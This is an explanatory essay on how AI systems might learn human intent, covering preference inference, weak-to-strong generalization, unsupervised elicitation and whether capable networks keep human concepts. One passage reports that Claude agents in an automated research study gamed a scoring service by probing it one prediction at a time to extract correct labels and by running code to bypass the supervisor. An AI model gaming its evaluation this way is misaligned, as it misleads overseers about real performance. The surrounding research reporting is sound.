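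For example, a system might describe each machine by the sum and the difference of its benefit and harm. The harmless design (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), the simple design (1, 1) becomes (2, 0), and the complicated design (5, 1) becomes (6, 4). From the first two designs' scores of 3 and −7, the system finds weights of −3.5 for the sum and 6.5 for the difference. It has no separate concept of harm, but it correctly values the complicated design at 6 × (−3.5) + 4 × 6.5 = 5.

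This works because a simple translation exists, in which harm is half the sum minus half the difference. In general, a model covers the true one if some linear translation turns the model's features into human ones, both for what is really present and for what people believe is present. Nobody needs to find the translation for this to hold. Natural latents are one reason to expect translations between different minds' concepts, but those translations may not be linear.

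A model with a longer list is more likely to cover the true one, but it may leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand that must press a button on a two-by-two grid. An evaluator sees the grid from only one side and can't tell some mirror-image arrangements apart. If the model allows mirror images to have different weights, the evaluator's verdicts can't determine those weights. The ambiguity disappears if the developer assumes that rotated and mirrored arrangements have equal weights, which is reasonable because the evaluator doesn't care how the scene is oriented.

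Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data, as follows.

1. A very capable network reads the full record of what happened. The activity of its neurons serves as the list of true feature strengths.
2. An altered version of the network reads what the person saw. Its activity should represent what the person believed.
3. Training finds weights for the altered version's neurons that predict the person's verdicts.
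4. The developer applies the same weights to the original network to estimate the true value.

The main reason for optimism is that researchers have found that many human concepts appear as simple linear patterns in the activity of neural networks. A network used for cases people can't judge would have to be extremely capable, because it must detect features that people can't. In 2025 Lang and Forré gave the truth of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a feature that only a vastly superhuman system could detect.

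They call the second step the most speculative, because the altered network has to share people's blind spots. This is easiest when people make mistakes only because they can't see something, since the developer can then hide the same thing from the network. Otherwise, the developer might ask the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a version from earlier in its training. But a network can imitate a person's mistaken answer while representing the truth internally, and an earlier version, though it knows less, may have quite different blind spots from people's.

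The third step could also require an enormous variety of cases. The human list might have only fifty entries, but if the network's activity can vary in 10,000 independent directions, people's verdicts have to cover all of them, unless the developer can rule out many weights in advance.

Ordinary training from human feedback skips the second step and treats people as if they had noticed everything the network detects. In this model, the system therefore learns J instead of V. Researchers have experimented with another approach, which is to train only on cases that people judge correctly.

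### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

A system that lacks information about people's beliefs might use their behaviour to infer both what they believe and what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough for this.

They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) exactly matches the person's behaviour. The observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help.

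Every reward function fits the person's behavior, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and behaves as the person does. If a system has to act on one of these reward functions, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them is at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

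- The person wants nothing and just acts this way.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Simplicity also can't distinguish the true explanation from its opposite. A grandmaster who wants to win and is very good at it makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and is equally bad at it. Turning one explanation into the other only requires adding two minus signs, so the programs that express them have almost the same length, and the true one may not be shorter. In the example with the machines, people might like harm, at +10 a unit, and believe that the simple design prevents one unit of it. They would still rate that design 3 − 10 = −7, but the complicated design would be worth 25.

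Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that the accepted explanation has to specify which behaviour is a mistake and how large the mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most of us would call this a bias but would call paying extra for better chocolate a preference, though nothing in the behaviour distinguishes the two.

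A critic has objected that the same reasoning would stop physicists from finding the laws of nature, since they could always explain history as fully specified by the starting conditions. Perhaps the sensible explanation of human behaviour is also the shortest. This is a good reply to the conjecture, but not to the problem of the two minus signs. A system that serves people also has to choose the right one of the two explanations, even though both predict people's behaviour equally well.

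The problem becomes harder when a system can change how people behave. If an advertisement persuades someone to buy a product, they may really want it, or the advertisement may have overridden what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations can fit the same behaviour. Both can also fit the behaviour of a generation that plan D's schools have taught to love its jobs.

### Assumptions that would be enough

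Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system can't deduce what people want or how rational they are from observation alone, and that it needs *normative assumptions* about one or the other. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. But they don't share all of them. In research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

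Economists know of assumptions that let us work out a person's rewards from their choices in simple settings. Suppose a person faces 10 situations with 4 options in each, and we know how often they choose each option, what they believe about the consequences and how much they care about the future. The frequencies in each situation must add up to 1, so we have 30 independent facts from which to find 40 rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if we also know the reward of one option in each situation, we can calculate the other 30. If we instead know the rewards, as we would for a chess player who only wants to win, we can sometimes work out the person's beliefs. But with an economic plan, we know neither the rewards nor the beliefs.

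De Font-Reaulx defends the assumption that people generally act to get what they want, given their beliefs, and combines it with what we already know about the person. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. If we know that he hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation. But we have to learn that somehow, and anything Ben says about anchovies is also behaviour we have to interpret.

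A weaker assumption is that people get better at pursuing what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning how to act well. It proves that some methods can infer the learner's goal under certain assumptions about how the learner improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. People could barely improve this way at choosing thirty-year economic plans, because they would see the results of very few.

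Experiments can sometimes replace assumptions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that when a user's bias is fixed, an observer who sees only actions can't distinguish biased users from unbiased ones, even across different environments. If the bias depends on the user's beliefs, as confirmation bias does, the observer can identify it by temporarily setting the rewards to zero. This method can fail for fixed biases.

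Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes a more ambitious possibility. People label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the system learns to distinguish them well enough to make sense of psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about their motives. Without those labels, it might treat a psychology paper as just more human behaviour to predict.

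Armstrong also describes a pessimistic case, in which preferences and biases are too tangled for a few examples to separate. The system would make large mistakes wherever people had provided no labels, and greater intelligence would not help. A commenter suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, because many biases affect the two differently. For example, someone may spend impulsively but still approve of saving. This comparison might reduce the number of labels needed, but people's approval is also unreliable on tasks beyond what they can evaluate.

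Another option is to examine the person's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want the money and calculate that Bob probably has the worse hand, or she may want to please him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better one. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which was true, but only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" actually represented her chance of winning. The parts of a brain have no names, so somebody would first have to work out what each one represents.

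## Experiments on models taught by weaker judges

If behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, pretraining might supply the missing assumptions. Wentworth's hope of alignment by default is that the model will already have the relevant concept, so people's flawed judgments only have to identify it. Researchers have tested this idea by having weak models teach stronger ones.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

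When tasks are too hard for humans to evaluate, nobody can mark the results of experiments on them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) therefore used a small model in place of the human evaluators and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system.

1. The researchers train the small model on correct answers to a task. It becomes the *supervisor*, and it still makes many mistakes. It then labels a set of new examples.
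2. They train a large pretrained model, the *student*, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of how well the student could do with a perfect teacher.

A student that only copied its supervisor would get the same score. If it does better, Burns and colleagues call this *weak-to-strong generalization*, and they measure it by the share of the gap that the student recovers:

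performance gap recovered (PGR) = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student closed 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones, and a negative PGR means the student did worse than its supervisor.

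Calculating a PGR requires the correct answers, which the experimenters know and keep from the student. The supervisor's labels are like human judgment J, and the correct answers are like the intended value V. The experiments can therefore test whether a student follows V where its supervisor is wrong, but not whether V exists in cases like plan D, the strange economic plan, where nobody has the correct answer.

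### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The table shows the results of simply training the student on the supervisor's labels.

| Task | What counts as correct | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, on topics such as ethics and common sense | The dataset's answer | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often over 0.5 for the largest students |
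| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 0.4 when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | The answer that a human rater preferred | About 0.1, and almost never over 0.2 |

Of these tasks, reward modelling is the closest to learning intent, because the correct answer depends on what people prefer, unlike the best move in chess. It also matters most for alignment, and it had the weakest results. But even here the "correct" labels are raters' verdicts, so a student with a PGR of 1 would have recovered J, including the raters' mistakes, from a small model's poor imitation of J.

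The students copied some of their supervisors' errors, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the training data was over. Stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.05, but identifying that point requires correct answers to test the student against.

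As one remedy, Burns and colleagues trained the student on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own best guess. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student's best guess is "true". With equal weights, the target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so training now favours "true". On the language tasks, this raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest student and the weakest supervisor. In chess, training in stages, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped more, though neither method worked in every setting.

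The students' internal activity also seemed to contain more information about the right answers than their outputs showed. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train a linear readout of the large model's internal activity. The readout was right 72% of the time on the original model, and 78% after the model had trained on the supervisor's flawed labels. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. The flawed labels had apparently made the right concept easier to find inside the network, though the researchers still needed correct answers to find it.

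Two features of the design could make these results too optimistic. First, the students had not learned to predict small language models during pretraining, and larger students copied the supervisor's errors less. Future systems will have been trained on a great deal of text about how people think and go wrong, so human errors may be much easier for them to copy. Second, the students' pretraining data probably included human answers to similar questions, while no text contains superhuman answers. Burns and colleagues checked this second problem on a small scale with image models. A student that had learned from unlabeled pictures still did much better than AlexNet, the old image classifier that taught it.

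### Why a student can do better than its teacher

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that this can happen in a simplified setting. Each example contains an easy clue, a hard clue or both, as a photograph of a dog might show its face, its tail or both. The weak model can use only the easy clue, so it guesses when that clue is missing.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 examples have only the easy clue, 400 have both clues and 100 have only the hard one. The weak model labels the first 900 correctly and half of the last 100, so it is right 95% of the time. The hard clue appears in 500 examples, and 450 of those have correct labels. A student that can detect the hard clue will learn what it means from these examples and can correct the other 50. But if training continues until the student fits every label, it has to memorize the 50 mistakes. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, this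 overtraining removed nearly all of the student's advantage.

The proof requires enough examples with both clues. For human judges, this means that whatever they can't see in the hard cases must often appear beside something they do recognise, which is similar to Lang and Forré's completeness condition. It also matters that the weak model's mistakes on the hard cases are random, because if they followed a simple rule, the student could learn that rule instead.

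Other theories rely on a student with greater capacity than its teacher or more restrictions on its training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student could beat its teacher even with the same capacity and training rule, and without early stopping.

Such training also has limits. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies label refinement, in which developers show the strong model some of the weak model's answers, ask it to answer the questions itself, and train it on its new answers. The paper's theory treats a language model as a mixture of several ways of answering and assumes that alignment changes only their proportions.

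Suppose an ideally aligned model would answer carefully 80% of the time and carelessly 20% of the time. The strong model correctly recognises which way to answer from the weak model's examples nine times out of ten. Its refined answers will be careful 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Training on more of these answers reproduces the 74% more exactly but never raises it to 80%.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that training directly on the weak labels also leaves an error that more data can't remove. An idealized procedure could remove it by combining the weak labels with the strong model's original behaviour, so the data contain the necessary information. However, the procedure may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

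### When the new cases look different

Recovery varies greatly between tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to teach a 14-billion-parameter model. These are the percentages of correct answers after ordinary training on GPT-2's labels.

| Questions | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.4 | 0.46 |
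| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 64.9 | 65.9 | 89.9 | 0.04 |
| Everyday situations (CosmosQA) | 67.2 | 72.0 | 89.7 | 0.21 |

On the yes-or-no questions, letting the student rely on its own answers in the way Burns and colleagues suggested made it worse than GPT-2, with a PGR of −0.11. Lang and colleagues did better by training the student to predict whether it knew the answer, and using GPT-2's label only when it didn't. The student learned to make these predictions from correct answers to other sets of questions. This method raised the three PGRs to 0.65, 0.15 and 0.35. *Trust Functions* (2026) takes a related approach, using a model's internal activity to decide which weak labels to rely on.

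In these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of example it trained on. People judging superhuman work would often face something unfamiliar as well as difficult. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of unfamiliarity with a supervisor that had trained on ordinary photographs and then had to label distorted ones. The student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion.

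Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each of them on the rest. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, though its training didn't identify which one that was. RAVEN beat the best alternative methods by over 30% on unfamiliar data. But the method works only if the supervisors make different mistakes, and people judging an economic plan might all miss the same thing.

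Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three sets of human preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Models with 1 to 2 billion parameters taught 8-billion-parameter models on one set, and the researchers tested the students on the other two sets in the same category.

Success on familiar data often didn't carry over to other data. In one case, a student had a PGR of over 15 on the set it trained on but scored 0.39 percentage points below its supervisor on another set. PGR can be absurdly high when the supervisor is already close to the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 80.0, the ceiling model 80.1 and the student 81.5, the PGR is 15, though the student has gained only 1.5 points.

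Le and colleagues suspect that training on narrow feedback distorts useful concepts from pretraining, so they added a penalty for moving the student's internal activity away from that of the original pretrained model. Unlike the penalties described earlier, which keep a system's outputs close to a base model's, this one applies to internal representations and leaves the student's verdicts freer to change. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. In one of its failures, the student scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

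This is some evidence that human-like concepts can be worth preserving even when human-like outputs are not. But it is hard to know how much of the remaining loss is due to the student models, because the preference sets come from different projects that gave raters different instructions. Some of the disagreement may be between raters who meant different things by "helpful".

### AI agents that look for better methods

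AI systems have already improved on the methods that people designed for teaching a model with a weaker supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (covered in the newsletter Import AI, April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings. The student model had to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. It had four billion parameters, and its supervisor had half a billion.

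Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of their simpler methods had a PGR of 0.75. It uses the strong model's representations to find similar examples, and favours examples whose weak labels match those of similar ones. The student then trains on the half that matches best.

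The agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions to a service that had the correct answers and returned the PGR. Nobody could provide that service for a task past the human evaluation limit. The students never trained on the correct answers, but the agents used the scores to choose between methods. The agents also found ways to cheat. For example, they changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to discover the correct label. On programming tasks, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the supervisor unnecessary.

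Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of task. The best one worked for both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only for mathematics. When they tried another of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public tests of alignment failures, which again provided a score to improve.

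### From easy cases to hard ones

People could give reliable verdicts on easy cases, rather than flawed ones on hard cases, and hope that the system generalizes. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies from 2024 that encouraged this hope. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues found that training on easy problems doesn't always help a model solve harder ones, but that reward models can generalize from easy problems to hard ones. If the finding about reward models holds widely, learning to recognise a good solution may generalize further than learning to produce one, and the case for relying on a model of intent depends on this.

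Kordi and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, using a formula from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability is two units above a question's difficulty gets it right about 88% of the time, compared with about 12% when its ability is two units below. The researchers sorted six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew, and it sometimes made a model worse.

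They also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. A question's school grade, for instance, was a poor predictor of how well models would answer it. This makes it difficult to predict how far training on people's verdicts will generalize. A case just past the human evaluation limit might be very unlike anything the system has learned to handle, while one far past it might be easy. All of these questions had known answers, so the experiments didn't include any cases past the limit.

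### Doing without human labels

If pretraining has already taught a model what "true" or "helpful" means, developers may not need human labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, in which a pretrained model labels its own training data. It searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

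U(D) = α · Σ log P(label of x | all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where P is the pretrained model's probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, as it can if they all follow one idea that the model knows. The second part rules out contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A.

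The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up and occasionally if it goes down, which helps it recover from poor early choices. Finally, the researchers train the model on the finished labels.

One of their examples has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Labelling them false, true, false, true is consistent, but so is true, false, true, false. This is much like Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling what a person wants from the exact opposite. Here, the assumption needed to choose between the two labellings comes from pretraining, where the model learned how people use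 the word "harmless".

The table compares the accuracy of models trained on these labels with that of models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Outside labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% |

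The outside labels are correct answers, except for helpfulness, where they come from individual human raters. The model is far better than people at the blog task. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been a poor guide, but the model reached about 80% without them. Wen and colleagues could measure accuracy because the bloggers had stated their gender.

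They also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety, and worse at mathematics and programming.

To find the method's limits, Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only to judge which of two poems was better, and it matched that person's preferences no better than chance. The method can bring out a widely shared idea of quality, but nobody can expect it to discover an individual taste that its data doesn't reveal. It would have the same trouble with preferences about plan D that citizens had not yet formed. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which coherence works by favouring labels that fit the pretrained model's prior. If that prior represents what people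 call fair more clearly than what is fair, coherence alone gives no reason to expect labels that track what is fair.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels and one that trains on easy examples, and showed that such methods can easily find the wrong concept. They did not test training students on weak labels. When they added a remark to math problems saying that some character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than whether they were true.

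They also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe, as real data might be. They measured the chance that a method would rank a random safe example above a random malicious one, where guessing would score 50%. No label-free method got above 75%. The method that learned from easy labelled examples reached 87% with a large model, but only 67% with a small one. A few reliable human judgments may therefore be valuable when the cases that matter are rare.

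Their last test is the closest to a case with no correct answer. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what society ought to do. A good method would give firm verdicts on the mathematics and intermediate scores to the political claims. Some methods judged the mathematics well, but all of those were roughly as confident about the political claims. On a real task without known answers, nobody would see this failure in the scores. A government that used such a method to compare plan D with a familiar reform could get a confident ranking even if what its citizens want didn't determine one.

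## Whether systems that outperform people keep human concepts

The student models in these experiments could correct their teachers partly because pretraining had given them useful human concepts. Wentworth's alignment by default, Lang and Forré's translation of a network's features into human ones, and Carlsmith's rules against deceiving people or seizing power also depend on such concepts. All of these approaches require systems that are much better than people at their tasks to keep the concepts. Researchers have looked for human concepts in networks that recognise pictures or play chess at least as well as people do.

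### Whether networks are growing more alike

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and similar inputs usually produce similar lists. Researchers can't directly compare the lists of two networks, because one may have 1,000 numbers and the other 4,000. They instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For a given picture, they find the ten other pictures whose lists are closest to it in each network. If four pictures appear in both sets of ten, the score for the original picture is 0.4. The average over all pictures is the networks' *mutual nearest-neighbour* score.

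*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applied this measure to 78 vision networks with different designs, training data and training goals. Networks that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly. The paper also compared vision networks with language models, giving the vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks.

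Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As a network takes on more tasks, fewer representations work for all of them, so a more general network has less freedom in how it represents the world. This proposal is close to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. If the proposal is right, human concepts might survive because any capable system needs them.

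Later work has weakened the evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can have higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. The networks represent each picture with thousands of numbers, but the comparisons use only about a thousand pictures, so some patterns match by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the larger networks have more chances of a lucky match.

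To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the score many times. They took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded, and treated it as the new zero:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

If the original score s is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, for example, the corrected score is only 0.14.

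They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Chance affects that measure much less, because two random sets of ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures overlap by only about 1%. In further tests, the models increasingly agreed on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

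There is good evidence that networks are converging, but on less than Huh and colleagues suggested. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations line up, but rejects the idea that they are converging on an underlying reality. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

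### Why similar networks can have different concepts

Even a perfect similarity score would not show that two networks have the same concepts, because the score compares how the networks arrange things, and a concept also needs a boundary. Suppose two networks arrange 1,000 plants identically, from the smallest shrub to the tallest oak. Their similarity is 1 on any of these measures, but one network might treat every plant over three metres as a tree, and the other only those over six.

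The choice of test cases causes another problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that these similarity measures cannot solve what philosophers call the *disjunction problem*. Suppose part of a network becomes active for pictures of horses and for some pictures of cows on dark nights. It may represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent "horse, or cow on a dark night" and always be right. The activity is the same in both cases. Gao's worry about real trees and convincing fakes is a problem of this kind.

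If the test pictures contain no fake trees, a network with the concept "tree" and one with the concept "looks like a tree" can get the same similarity score. These scores come from collections of familiar things, but a strong search for solutions may produce unfamiliar ones.

These scores also compare networks with one another. Networks might all converge on concepts that people don't share, so comparing them with people is important too.

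### Better at recognising pictures, but not more human-like

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, made this comparison using a task in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. They took 1.46 million such answers from earlier work and checked how often each network's representations implied the same choice. Guessing would match a third of the time, and the best possible score is about 67% because people disagree with each other.

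Networks that were better at classifying photographs were hardly any better at matching people's choices. The correlation was 0.099, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Making a network larger didn't consistently help, but training it on more varied data did. Among models trained on both pictures and text, the better classifiers matched people less well.

The networks often contained the information needed to match people, but weighted it differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's choices to learn a linear transformation of each network's representation. This made the networks agree with people much more often, even on pictures and tasks not used to learn the transformation. That is encouraging for Lang and Forré's method, which requires a linear translation between a network's features and human ones. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction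 Levels* (2024) reports that retraining networks to match human similarity judgments also brought every model tested closer to people.

For years, networks that classified photographs more accurately were also better at predicting how neurons respond to pictures in the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the primate brain that helps to recognise objects. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that this relationship had reversed, based on tests of 135 networks against recordings from two monkeys. One network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, predicted the neurons' responses as well as another with 84.9%.

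*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same reversal in a larger analysis. Networks predicted the neurons better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, then worse as it rose further. Of the hundreds of networks the researchers tested themselves, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more so. One of those four, from 2023, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

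The researchers also asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that help them recognise the object in it. The most accurate networks relied on different parts, such as background textures and watermarks. A network that recognises boats partly by the water around them will label most photographs correctly, but it may fail when the boat is on a lawn.

But networks can become more accurate without becoming less human-like. In the 2023 study, the researchers trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on parts of the picture that people consider unimportant. These networks predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others, and the method doesn't reduce a network's accuracy. However, it needs people to highlight the important parts, which they were able to do for 200,000 pictures but nobody could do for plan D, the strange economic plan that works.

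This evidence about superhuman systems is indirect. Only four of the networks were more accurate than people, and monkey neurons are not the same as human concepts. People also wrote the labels, so a "superhuman" network here applies human categories more reliably than people do. The networks' answers still used human categories because training rewarded them, even though the networks reached those answers in less human ways.

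Brian Cheung, one of the researchers behind the convergence hypothesis, thinks that moving away from the brain can be an advantage for AI systems. *Beneficial Misalignment* (Cheung, 2026), a post on the website of the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, argues that resembling people is a useful sign of competence only until a system reaches human level. After that, requiring it to process information as people do may limit it to what people can achieve. Cheung's example is a move that helped the Go program AlphaGo win a game in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Cheung would therefore judge systems by whether they achieve the goals people care about, such as cures and discoveries.

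This applies the argument for intent over outputs to a system's internal workings. It is persuasive about how a system looks for a cure, but somebody still has to state the goal, and the system has to connect words such as "cure" to the right things in the world. The concepts that define the goal therefore have to stay close to human ones, even if the rest of the system doesn't.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

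AlphaZero is a better test of whether human concepts appear without human labels, because it learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched the network for human chess concepts, such as whether a player is in check or how safe the king is. For each concept, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates the concept from the network's internal activity, and many of the probes were accurate.

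Some concepts became harder to find as AlphaZero improved. The chess engine Stockfish calculates a material score, which adds up the worth of each side's pieces, and a measure of threats. Late in training, both became less predictable from AlphaZero's later layers. AlphaZero may have replaced these concepts with better ones, or it may have stored them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern within a single network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for six strategic ideas were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deep ones. Accuracy also fell by around ten percentage points when the researchers trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions.

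They conclude that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable, but they compared the layers of one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. The last layers have to choose a move, so they may discard information that earlier layers have already used. The drop on Chess960 is more relevant to superhuman tasks, because it suggests that even a simple concept like control of the centre can depend on familiar positions.

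### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If a superhuman system has concepts that people lack, people might be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such concepts and teach them to four top chess players, all current or former world champions.

The researchers began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas that it learned late. In each position, AlphaZero's search looks at many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's internal activity after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ its activity after t moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights v that satisfies

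v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. The result picks out something that is at least as strong at every step of the good plan as at the same step of the bad one. This is a candidate concept, and nobody has to name it or know in advance what to look for. (For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.)

Most candidate concepts were useless or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it, and trained that version on some of those positions. They kept the concept only if the training helped the early version find the right moves in other positions involving the same concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

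Next, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each concept better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

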